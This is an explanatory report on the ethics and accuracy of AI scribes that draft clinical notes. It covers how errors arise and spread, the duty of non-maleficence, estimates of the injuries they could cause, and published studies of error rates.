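# Non-maleficence and AI-written clinical notes: testing, monitoring and manual review

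## How does an AI scribe write a clinical note, and how can an error in it harm a patient?

An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts a clinical note from it. In the United States people often call it an ambient scribe, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England calls it ambient voice technology. A clinical note records what the patient reported during a visit, what the clinician found, what the clinician thinks is wrong and what should happen next. Clinicians who treat the patient later rely on the note, and often have no other account of the visit.

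With an AI scribe, a language model drafts the clinical note and the clinician reads, corrects and signs it, whereas older dictation software typed what the clinician dictated. Scribes are attractive because they might save time. By some estimates, clinicians spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour with patients. But some drafts leave out, distort or invent facts about the patient. Medical ethics has long included a duty of non-maleficence, which means not causing harm or imposing an unjustified risk of it. Whether using a tool known to make errors is consistent with that duty depends on how the errors arise, how they reach patients, and what safeguards exist to stop them.

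### How many clinicians use one

Adoption figures vary widely depending on what is counted, and counts of hospitals give the highest figure. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals that use health records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient tool or were installing one by June 2025. The study counted every hospital in an adopting health system as an adopter, so the figure probably overstates use on the wards.

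Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians reported using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, a network for doctors, surveyed 3,151 US physicians and found that 29% used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Use is higher among primary care doctors. Half of those in the US have used AI to write notes and 45% to record and transcribe visits, according to a West Health-Gallup survey that Thompson (2026) reported in November in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

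Clinicians who have an AI scribe don't necessarily use it at every visit. One academic health system gave a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and by the end of March it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026).

*Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 used an AI scribe and another 39% intended to adopt one soon. British use has very likely grown since. In July 2026, NHS England announced a national rollout that starts with hospital appointments that don't require an overnight stay (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*).

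AI scribes are already used widely enough for rare errors to matter. The news outlet PYMNTS reports that Abridge, one of the most widely adopted products, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year. If one note in 10,000 contained a serious error, Abridge alone would produce 10,000 such notes a year.

### From microphone to medical record

AI scribe products differ, but *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes a sequence of stages common to all of them. Each stage works only from the output of the one before it, so a fact lost early usually stays lost.

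An AI scribe first records the visit through a microphone, which picks up voices and room noise. The device measures the signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. At OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, the cardiologist asks for the patient's consent and taps a phone to start recording, and the phone uploads the audio when the visit ends (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*). Information that nobody says aloud never enters the system, such as which knee hurts when a patient only points to it, or a rash that a doctor sees but doesn't describe. Noise and overlapping voices make the recorded speech less clear.

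Speech recognition then turns the numbers into a transcript. The software looks for the words that best fit both the sound and the patterns in its training data, so it is more likely to get unusual words wrong, including drug names. At OLVG, it transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence saying that the patient was having no fun. Errors this absurd are easy to notice, but a drug name transcribed as the name of another drug would be harder to spot. Kuhn also cites research on home-care visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients, although that research tested only transcription, not complete AI scribes.

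The software must also work out who said what. It groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. If it assigns the wrong role, the note can be wrong even when every word was transcribed correctly. For example, a doctor's question about seizures might be recorded as the patient's report of having them, or a mother's illness might be recorded as her son's.

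Next, a large language model writes the draft by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text, based on the transcript and instructions about the note's format. It has to condense a long conversation into a page, and Kuhn lists several errors it can make in doing so. The model can drop a relevant fact, fill in a detail that typically accompanies the patient's complaint, record a denied symptom as present, overstate the clinician's certainty, or keep a dose that the patient corrected a minute later. Meijer and de Jong once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment.

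Transcription errors do not always reach the note. In one set of simulated visits that Kuhn summarises, only about a fifth did, so the drafting model evidently discards or repairs many misheard words. Most of the errors in those notes were omissions. The accuracy of a product's speech recognition is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its notes.

Some products also give the model access to the patient's chart. At OLVG, the model can match a spoken "diuretic" to the furosemide 20 mg on the medication list, which it could not do from the recording alone. With the same access, it can presumably also copy an old mistake from the chart into a new note.

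The OLVG draft appears in the record system 15 to 60 seconds after the recording ends. The clinician then reads and edits it, and takes responsibility for its content by signing it. Kuhn warns that fluent prose may discourage the scrutiny this step needs. In Meijer and de Jong's own practice, specialists who were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan found that habit unsafe with AI drafts, in which every line needs reading.

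Once signed, the note becomes part of the permanent record. OLVG deletes its recordings after a week, after which nobody can compare the note with what people said.

### Kinds of error

A note contains a documentation error when it differs from what people said, found or decided in the visit in a way that could mislead a later reader. The examples below are invented.

| Error class | What happened in the visit | What the draft note contains |
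|---|---|---|
| Omission: the note lacks a relevant fact | The patient mentions that her chest pain spreads to her left arm | "Chest pain for two days" |
| Fabrication: a statement has no basis in the visit | Nobody listens to the patient's lungs | "Lungs clear" |
| Wrong detail: the drug, dose, side of the body or a "no" is wrong | "I take 5 milligrams" | "Takes 50 mg" |
| Wrong speaker: a statement belongs to someone else | The daughter says that she herself has diabetes | "Patient has diabetes" |
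| Hardened uncertainty: a possibility becomes a diagnosis | "This could be early heart failure" | "Heart failure" |

Fabrications, which many sources call hallucinations, attract the most attention, but omissions may be harder to catch. A doctor can see a fabricated lung examination in the note and question it, but has to remember a missing symptom unprompted.

Errors of the same type can differ widely in seriousness. For example, omitting a patient's holiday plans from a note is unlikely to cause harm, but omitting an allergy could. In this report, a serious error is one that could plausibly injure a patient if nobody corrects it.

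### A missing penicillin allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees a new family doctor about her blood pressure. Near the end of the visit she mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the doctor says they will keep that in mind. The AI scribe's note covers her blood pressure accurately but omits the penicillin reaction. The doctor signs it between appointments. Six weeks later she goes to an urgent care clinic with an infected tooth. The clinician there opens the shared record, sees no allergy, and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. She takes the first capsule at home and has a severe allergic reaction.

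Somebody or something could have stopped the error at each of these points:

1. During the visit, the doctor could have typed the allergy into the record's allergy list, a separate field that prescribing software checks.
2. At drafting, the model could have kept the allergy, or a second program could have compared the draft with the transcript and flagged the gap.
3. At sign-off, the doctor could have remembered the remark and added it.
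4. After sign-off, the patient could have read her note online and reported the gap, or an auditor could have checked the note against the recording while the recording still existed.
5. At the urgent care clinic, the prescriber could have asked about allergies.
6. At the pharmacy, the pharmacist could have asked the same question.
7. At home, the patient could have recognised amoxicillin as a penicillin, if she knew that it was one.

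Several of the seven chances to catch the error can fail together. The urgent care prescriber and the prescribing software both use the record that lacks the allergy, so the software raises no alert. After sign-off, most of the checks that still work require someone to go back to the patient or the recording. The problem gets worse if the drafting model writes "no known drug allergies" under a standard heading, because a prescriber who sees that false statement instead of a blank may see less reason to ask about allergies.

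A doctor typing the note from memory could also have forgotten the allergy. The case therefore shows how an error in a note can lead to injury, but it does not show whether AI scribes make this more or less common.

### How an error spreads

The urgent care prescriber in the penicillin case read the original note, but many later readers see only text derived from it. Clinicians often start a new note by copying parts of an old one, and a referral letter based on a faulty note passes the error to a specialist who may never see the original. If a note drops the "could be" from a doctor's "could be heart failure", billing staff can code heart failure as a diagnosis, with no trace of the doctor's uncertainty. After a few rounds of this, several documents by different people may appear to confirm one another when they all come from a single draft.

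Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) note in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that copying and pasting had already produced "note bloat", the build-up of long and repetitive records. They report that the effect of AI scribes on it was still unknown.

A note's later readers may now include AI. In the American Medical Association survey, 28% of physicians reported using AI to summarise charts, up from 12% in 2024. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested what happens when a language model reads a record that already contains AI-written text. They took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical care records that predates AI-written notes. Seven "reader" models each read an admission's notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. The team then altered the records and had the models write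 that part again.

To study bloat, the team inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted equal lengths of copied human text or boilerplate. The readers' output got worse as the share of AI summaries grew, while the comparison texts mostly had little effect. At a 50% share, a language model acting as judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets of human notes. The effect was modest, about half the variation between repeated runs of the same summary, but all seven readers' output became less textually similar to the doctors' own summaries. Having a model reword human notes without changing their content did not measurably harm the output, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

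Liu and colleagues also studied diagnostic overcall, where AI documentation mentions a possible diagnosis that the record does not support and that a clinician would have left out. For each admission, they chose a diagnosis absent from the record and prepared two versions of one passage, identical except that one mentioned the diagnosis as an open possibility. They counted the overcall as carried forward if the reader included the diagnosis in a summary after reading the version that mentioned it, but not after reading the other.

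The main reader, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, carried forward 24.6% of overcalls when the diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it does not, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for five other readers ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When a different model wrote the overcalls, using fewer words, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%. The usual scores for summary quality did not detectably change, so a hospital monitoring only those scores would have missed the overcalls being carried forward.

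The machine readers mostly kept the hedges and presented the diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases, which is some evidence that they do not routinely turn possibilities into facts. But a diagnosis marked as "possible" can still harm a patient. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be overcalls, which is a weakness in the design. The main reader carried forward 7 of those 14, and the clinician thought 5 of the 7 were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The experiment used artificial errors and did not include the strongest commercial models. It also covered only one round of reading and writing, so it cannot show whether the hedges would disappear over repeated rounds of summarising.

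### Three safeguards

People who defend AI scribes despite such errors usually point to three safeguards. Pre-deployment testing checks a tool's output before the tool enters routine care. Post-deployment monitoring tracks output, edits, complaints and incidents once clinicians use the tool every day. In manual review, people read the notes, or write them themselves, where the tool cannot be trusted.

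"Manual review" can mean either sign-off review or manual fallback. In sign-off review, clinicians read and correct a draft before approving it, as they are supposed to do for every note. In manual fallback, they return to checking notes in full or writing them themselves, but only when the AI's output is unavailable or no longer trusted. In the penicillin case, sign-off review was the last check before the faulty note entered the record. Manual fallback would have protected the patient only if the clinic had already learned from testing or monitoring that its tool was omitting allergies.

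## What does the duty to do no harm require of a tool that sometimes errs?

The best-known modern account of non-maleficence is in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They proposed four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Beneficence is the duty to help people, for example by preventing harm to them, whereas the rules of non-maleficence are mostly prohibitions, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain or suffering".

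Arguments for AI scribes are mostly about benefits and arguments against them are mostly about harm, so it matters whether the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to benefit. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes Beauchamp and Childress's view that people have duties not to injure others that are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others". On that view, a hospital cannot simply subtract the injuries a scribe causes from the good it does. But Beauchamp and Childress also thought that strong enough reasons could outweigh the duty not to harm.

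### From causing harm to imposing risk

The duty to do no harm applies even though nobody who builds or uses an AI scribe means to hurt patients and most notes injure no one. *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* (Della Croce, 2023) explains that Beauchamp and Childress extended the duty from causing harm to imposing risks of harm, and that a doctor can breach it without any bad intention. Their test is due care, which means acting as a reasonable and prudent person would. People who fall short of it are negligent, whether they knowingly impose an unreasonable risk or carelessly impose one without realising it. A hospital is knowingly negligent if it knows its scribe leaves out allergies and adds no extra check, while a doctor who signs drafts unread because they usually look fine may be negligent through carelessness.

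DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, rejected the rule "Do not impose risk of harm" as too strict, because even opening a storm door carries a tiny risk of hitting a toddler on the other side. They settled on "Do not impose excessive risk of harm". Whether a risk is excessive depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the circumstances justify taking the risk. Imposing an excessive risk is wrong even when nobody is hurt, as when someone throws a rock onto a crowded beach and misses everybody. By the same reasoning, a clinic that lets an AI scribe run unchecked acts wrongly even in a year when no patient is harmed.

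### Why the standard cannot be "never harm"

Doctors who took "do no harm" literally could not perform surgery, which cuts healthy tissue, or give chemotherapy, which damages healthy cells. Nikolic (2026), in *Beyond Primum Non Nocere*, argues that medicine rarely offers a harmless option, because leaving a disease untreated does harm too. On this account, non-maleficence requires a doctor who causes harm to show that it serves a proportionate good and that no less harmful option was available.

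Taken literally, the duty to do no harm would also rule out notes written by clinicians, who forget, mishear and copy old mistakes. A hospital that refused every method known to err would keep no records, and that would surely injure more patients than using notes written by either clinicians or AI.

To judge whether an AI scribe does harm, we need to decide what to compare it with. DeGrazia and Millum hold that you harm someone if you make them worse off than they would have been without your intervention. In one of their examples, a pharmacist carelessly gives a sick child part of the prescribed dose. The child improves, but less than she would have on the full dose, so the pharmacist has harmed her.

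On this account, the baseline for judging a scribe depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to adopt one should compare the scribe's notes with those its clinicians would otherwise write. If the clinicians would have left out just as many allergies, adopting the scribe makes patients no worse off on average. A doctor deciding whether to sign a particular draft should compare it with the corrected note that a careful reading would produce. So a doctor can be wrong to sign a draft even if the hospital was right to adopt the scribe, and the doctor in the penicillin case cannot defend the signature by pointing out that handwritten notes also have gaps.

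### Harm reduction

Keeping an imperfect tool and surrounding it with safeguards resembles harm reduction, an approach from drug policy. According to Harm Reduction International's *What is Harm Reduction* (2021), the term covers efforts to reduce the harms of drug use among people "unable or unwilling to stop". The standard example is needle exchange, which gives clean syringes to people who inject drugs so that they do not infect one another.

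Dutch services were already offering needle exchange and methadone after the country's heroin crisis of the late 1970s, according to eCampusOntario's *Emergence of Harm Reduction*. The term "harm reduction" caught on in Britain in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who injected drugs, a period DrugWise's *Harm reduction* also gives for the term. Wellcome Collection, a London museum and library, recounts that Merseyside health officials met San Francisco's director of health promotion at a Dublin conference in 1985. They asked him what he wished his city had done in 1980, and he answered "needle exchange". Liverpool and the surrounding area soon had their own programme.

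Harm reduction and safeguards for AI scribes both accept that a risky practice will continue and try to make it less dangerous, without claiming to make it safe. But people who inject drugs bear much of the risk themselves and many cannot stop, whereas a hospital can stop using a scribe, and its patients bear the risk. Harm reduction is therefore a good reason to add safeguards to a scribe that clinicians will use anyway, but not to start using one. HRI also wants the people affected to take part in decisions. A hospital that followed this principle would ask patients, as well as doctors, what error rate they would accept.

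### The argument for using a scribe that errs

Few papers on medical AI examine non-maleficence closely. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, sorted 187 papers by their main ethical theme and placed only 3.2% under beneficence and non-maleficence. The case for using a scribe with safeguards can be put together from more general work on risk:

1. AI scribes make serious errors, and the people who build and use them can foresee this.
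2. Testing, monitoring and manual review lower the risk that these errors injure patients.
3. The remaining risk is no worse than that of a fair alternative, or the benefits justify it.
4. So using the scribe is permissible.

The errors are foreseeable as a general pattern, though not in individual notes. A hospital can predict that some drafts will omit an allergy without knowing which ones. It therefore cannot plead ignorance, and has to take precautions.

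Testing will miss some kinds of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of car airbags. Before their mass introduction around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies representing many body types, including infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. For the same reason, a hospital needs to monitor its AI scribe even after testing it well.

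Safeguards have to lower the risk enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, and only evidence about each safeguard can show whether they do. They almost certainly lower it somewhat, since a clinician who corrects even one dangerous draft has lowered it, but that is too weak to support the argument. A written policy that clinicians must check every draft protects nobody if they sign without reading. Precautions can also undermine one another. The encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of the *Titanic*, where better early barriers were of little help because they led people to neglect the lifeboats.

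**The remaining risk is acceptable.** Most of the disagreement is about this premise. A fair comparison is presumably with the note that the same clinician would write in the time realistically available. A perfect note is too strict a standard, but the notes an exhausted doctor types at midnight may be too lenient a one, particularly if the hospital could have reduced the workload in some other way. The comparison should also include dictation software and rival scribes.

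If the scribe turns out to be riskier than the alternatives, its defenders have to justify it by its benefits, and then it matters who receives them. Even a successful argument applies only to one product, in one setting, with the safeguards that people there actually carry out. A hospital would have to make the case again after a major software update.

### Estimating the injuries

A simple formula helps to make the comparison precise:

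expected injuries = notes × serious errors per note × share missed by review × chance that a missed error injures

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes with an AI scribe, and the drafts contain 0.02 serious errors per note, or 20 in total. Clinicians miss 40% of them, so 8 end up in signed notes. If each missed error has a 5% chance of injuring a patient, the result is

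1,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.4

or about one injury for every 2,500 notes.

Suppose the same clinicians, writing by hand, would leave 8 serious errors in 1,000 finished notes, each with the same 5% chance of causing injury. Expected injuries are again 0.4, so the scribe is no more dangerous than writing notes by hand, even though its drafts contained 20 errors. Comparing its raw drafts with finished human notes would make the scribe look much worse than it is, while comparing its edited notes with a doctor's first draft would make it look better than it is.

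A more accurate scribe may not reduce injuries. If an update halves the errors to 0.01 per note, but clinicians see fewer mistakes, check less carefully, and start to miss 80% of them, expected injuries remain at 0.4.

The last term in the formula is easy to get wrong because it covers only the errors that clinicians miss. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors are omissions, each with an 8% chance of causing injury, and 10 are fabrications, each with a 2% chance. If clinicians miss 7 omissions and 1 fabrication, the expected number of injuries is 7 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.58. Using the 5% average across all 20 errors would give 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, which understates the danger by nearly a third. If the errors that are hardest to spot are also the most harmful, a hospital needs to estimate them separately.

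An expected number of injuries also does not show how the injuries are distributed. The total could be low even if most of the injuries fell on patients whose accents the software handles badly. An average also does not distinguish scattered injuries from a disaster that harms many people at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk notes that someone who goes by expected deaths alone cannot prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, although a cautious person might well do so. This seems relevant to AI scribes, because a faulty update could put the same error into thousands of notes before anyone noticed, whereas doctors' errors are mostly independent of one another.

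### When several checks miss the same errors

A hospital might add a second check, such as a program that compares each draft with the transcript. If the clinician and the program each miss 40% of serious errors, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 16% get past both. That is correct only if the program does as well on the errors that the clinician misses as it does on errors in general. The correct calculation is

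share missed by both = share the clinician misses × share of those that the program also misses

If the program misses every error that the clinician misses, the answer is 40%, and the program has added nothing.

The entry on risk gives a standard engineering example. If three safety valves each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing is one in a billion only if the failures are independent. If all three valves are in the same factory hall, a single fire can destroy them together.

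Two checks on a note can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the 20 errors are easy and each check misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 70%. Each check still misses 40% overall. Together, the two checks miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of the total, instead of the 16% they would miss if every error were equally hard to catch. The table extends this invented example to three checks.

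| Number of checks | Errors left if the checks fail independently | Errors left if half the errors are hard for every check | Errors left if every check misses the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 8 |

In the middle case the third check removes fewer than 2 errors, and nearly all the errors that remain are hard ones.

With AI scribes, an automated check and a doctor's review are likely to miss some of the same errors. If the speech recognition transcribes one drug as another, a program that compares the note with the transcript will find no mismatch, and a hurried doctor may not question a plausible drug name. Clinicians may also read less carefully once they know that a program has checked the draft, and so miss more of the errors that the program missed.

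A hospital can measure how often its checks all miss the same errors by planting errors in test drafts and counting how many get past every check. It can also choose checks that draw on different information. For example, a patient who reads the note relies on her own memory of the visit, so she may catch an error that is in the transcript and that the doctor missed.

### Objections on behalf of patients, and one on behalf of the tool

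A surgical patient accepts an injury for the sake of her own health, and Nikolic relies on this when defending the harms of treatment. The comparison with an AI scribe is limited because the patient bears the risk of a wrong note while the clinician saves time. Adding up expected harms and benefits doesn't account for this difference. As *Risk Ethics* points out, that method always allows a large enough gain to one person to justify a loss to another.

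Defenders can reply that patients gain as well. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, suggest that a doctor who is less burned out and not typing may pay closer attention to the patient. The Stanford entry on risk proposes that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Whether an AI scribe meets this condition depends on how the saved time is used. Longer visits or shorter waiting lists would count in its favor. If the saved time only gives clinicians freer evenings, that benefits them but not patients, and it is hard to see why patients should accept more risk than they faced with handwritten notes.

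Patients may not have agreed to the risk either. Gerke and Simon discuss an invented patient, XY, who declines to be recorded because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. A medical assistant says that most patients consent, and the doctor says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation and dictation now." XY gives in and never asks the question. Even if the note were accurate, XY would have missed out on the advice because of the scribe. Patients who agree to be recorded also haven't necessarily agreed to the risk of errors in their medical records, which a consent form may not mention.

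One reply is that hospitals do not ask patients to approve every tool used in their care. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement in the implementation of artificial intelligence* (2023), Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues held workshops with 31 people, including patient representatives, doctors and software developers, about an AI system that examines cell samples for early signs of oesophageal disease. Some participants pointed out that laboratories do not tell patients how they process slides, and asked why AI should be different. This reply has some force for a tool that examines slides, but less for one that records private conversations. Patients should at least be able to refuse the scribe without pressure, so doctors must still be able to write notes without it.

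Patients' consent cannot settle whether a hospital may use an AI scribe that sometimes errs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, the US commission that set out the basic principles of research ethics in the 1970s held that researchers should not even ask people to consent to more risk than the likely benefits warrant. The same seems right for AI scribes. Consent does not make a careless deployment acceptable, and few patients can judge a risk that the hospital has not measured.

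Safeguards may also give companies an excuse to sell a poor product. If a clinician has to check every line, the vendor can treat each remaining error as the clinician's failure. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material, and use safeguards such as fire extinguishers only for hazards they cannot remove. No vendor can currently remove every error from an AI scribe, so some reliance on checking is unavoidable. But due care includes looking for less harmful ways to get the same result. A hospital that picks the less accurate of two similar products because "the doctors will check it" exposes patients to needless risk.

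The last objection is that refusing an AI scribe can also do harm if it leaves clinicians exhausted and their notes worse. One participant in the workshops held by Redrup Hill and colleagues said, "We need to seriously consider the risks if AI is not used." Others worried about "AI exceptionalism", by which they meant holding AI to a higher standard than people and so losing its benefits.

DeGrazia and Millum hold people responsible for harms they fail to prevent when they had a duty to prevent them, and hospitals have a duty to keep adequate records. I therefore think it is too quick to conclude that a hospital does less wrong by declining a helpful tool than by adopting a harmful one, just because causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A stronger argument against adopting an AI scribe is that doctors' exhaustion has other remedies, such as human scribes or less paperwork. If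 those remedies are out of reach and the AI scribe leaves fewer serious errors in signed notes, the duty not to harm patients counts in favour of using it.

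## How often are AI-written notes wrong, and why do the published rates differ?

Studies have found errors in between a third and nearly all of the notes that AI scribes draft. Published rates for fabrications alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on AI medical summaries. The rates differ partly because the products and recorded visits differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers count errors. Nearly all the figures below describe drafts that no clinician has yet corrected, so they apply to "serious errors per note" in the injury formula, not to the errors left in the final record.

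### A census of three products

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. In June and August 2026, the team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, called A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. Actors played the patients in 57 British primary care consultations, another 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the team wrote the remaining 40, so no real patients took part. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes from each, in different formats, so it supplied half of the notes.

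Language models did most of the counting:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and on the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated each candidate's importance, and the team kept the 5,898 it rated medium or high.
3. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

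Only 618 candidates remained. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The share of notes with errors was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but the team declines to rank the products because they did not all receive the consultations in the same way.

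The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits from a finding that scribes err often and that error rates are hard to compare. However, they used none of Composo's commercial products in the study, and they published their prompts and every verdict. They withheld the notes, citing the vendors' terms of service, so outsiders can rerun the method but cannot fully check the original count.

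Fox, a physician, reviewed 21 of the surviving findings without knowing which candidates the models had accepted, and upheld 20. A clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 out of 12. This is decent evidence that most of the 618 findings are real errors. However, the two reviewers accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, including all those the models had rejected, so they may have been inclined to agree.

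None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%. They caution against reading this as the rate for a scribe connected to a hospital's records. Access to a record might also prevent other errors, and it might not prevent every invented identity or date.

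### What the scribes got wrong

The table gives the five largest groups of errors, plus one small group that fitted none of the team's existing categories.

| Failure | Distinct errors (estimate) | Scribes affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 47 | A, B, C | Ibuprofen, which the patient takes for cramps, becomes the blood pressure drug nifedipine |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | A, B, C | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
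| Diagnosis missing | 32 | A | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented calendar date | 20 | B, C | "Yesterday" becomes August 9, 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 13 | B, C | A telephone consultation yields physical findings |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 2 | A, B | The note records a splint that the doctor had decided against |

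Some notes left out an allergy status that the doctor had asked about, as in the penicillin case. Scribe B made the opposite error in a consultation about chest pain, recording a definite aspirin allergy when the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

The invented examinations came from ten consultations in which the transcripts show that nobody examined the patient. In one, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section describing the rash. A later reader would think a doctor had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it over the telephone.

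The retracted treatment was a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still. The clinician proposed one, immediately said "not a thumb spica" and chose a brace instead, but the note reads "Thumb spica applied". Both errors of this kind came from one consultation, so they show that such errors can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

In a related and larger group of errors, the note records a plan as a completed action. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to book it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. These errors are worrying because the next clinician may not order a test that is already recorded as done.

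### One set of notes, four error rates

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on their method. They had Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, using the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

The strict instruction, used for the main count, was to reject a candidate if it was a justified inference, a normal documentation convention or clinically unimportant, or if the model was in doubt. The lenient instruction was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. Opus 5 accepted 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

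| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 breaking ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The error rate also depended on which model checked the notes. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Opus 5. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tie-breaker to Opus 5 barely changed the count, so the published 31.3% largely reflects how strict Opus 5 was.

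Some of the gap between strict and lenient review comes from trivial complaints, such as text under the wrong heading. Opus 5 and the other reviewing models accepted 4.3% of those complaints under the strict instruction, while Opus 5 accepted 88.5% under the lenient one. But strict review also rejected errors that clinicians took seriously. The findings checked by the two human reviewers included 13 that the models had rated important and then rejected. The human reviewers judged all 13 to be genuine errors and rated 11 as likely to affect a patient's care or safety. The sample is small, and the reviewers' readiness to agree is a concern here too. Even so, 31.3% probably underestimates the share of these notes that a careful doctor would want to correct.

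Under both instructions, reviewers could also judge only the candidate errors they were given. The table therefore omits any error that Opus 5 missed on all twelve passes or dismissed as unimportant at the second step.

In vendors' own research, the error rate also depends on who checks the notes and what they count as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor team whose flagged rate on a set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as hallucinations. At another vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing vendors' advertised error rates unless the same reviewer applied the same standard to notes from the same consultations.

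### Notes, sentences and errors

Studies also use different denominators, so their percentages are not interchangeable. One may report the share of *notes* with an error, another the share of *sentences* with an error, and another the share of *errors* that are omissions.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of notes with each type of error. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes from real visits and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of those drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had misattributed or included by mistake in 9.3%. They deducted points for at least one problem in 32% of the rated drafts, but not for errors they considered negligible, so the share with any error may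 be higher.

These physicians had been in the room, so they could notice when a draft left out an examination finding that nobody had said aloud, which a reviewer with only a transcript cannot do. But they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could have forgotten some of what the scribe left out. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

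The 32% is close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found two years later. The visits, products, reviewers and standards were all different, so the similar rates do not mean that scribes failed to improve in between.

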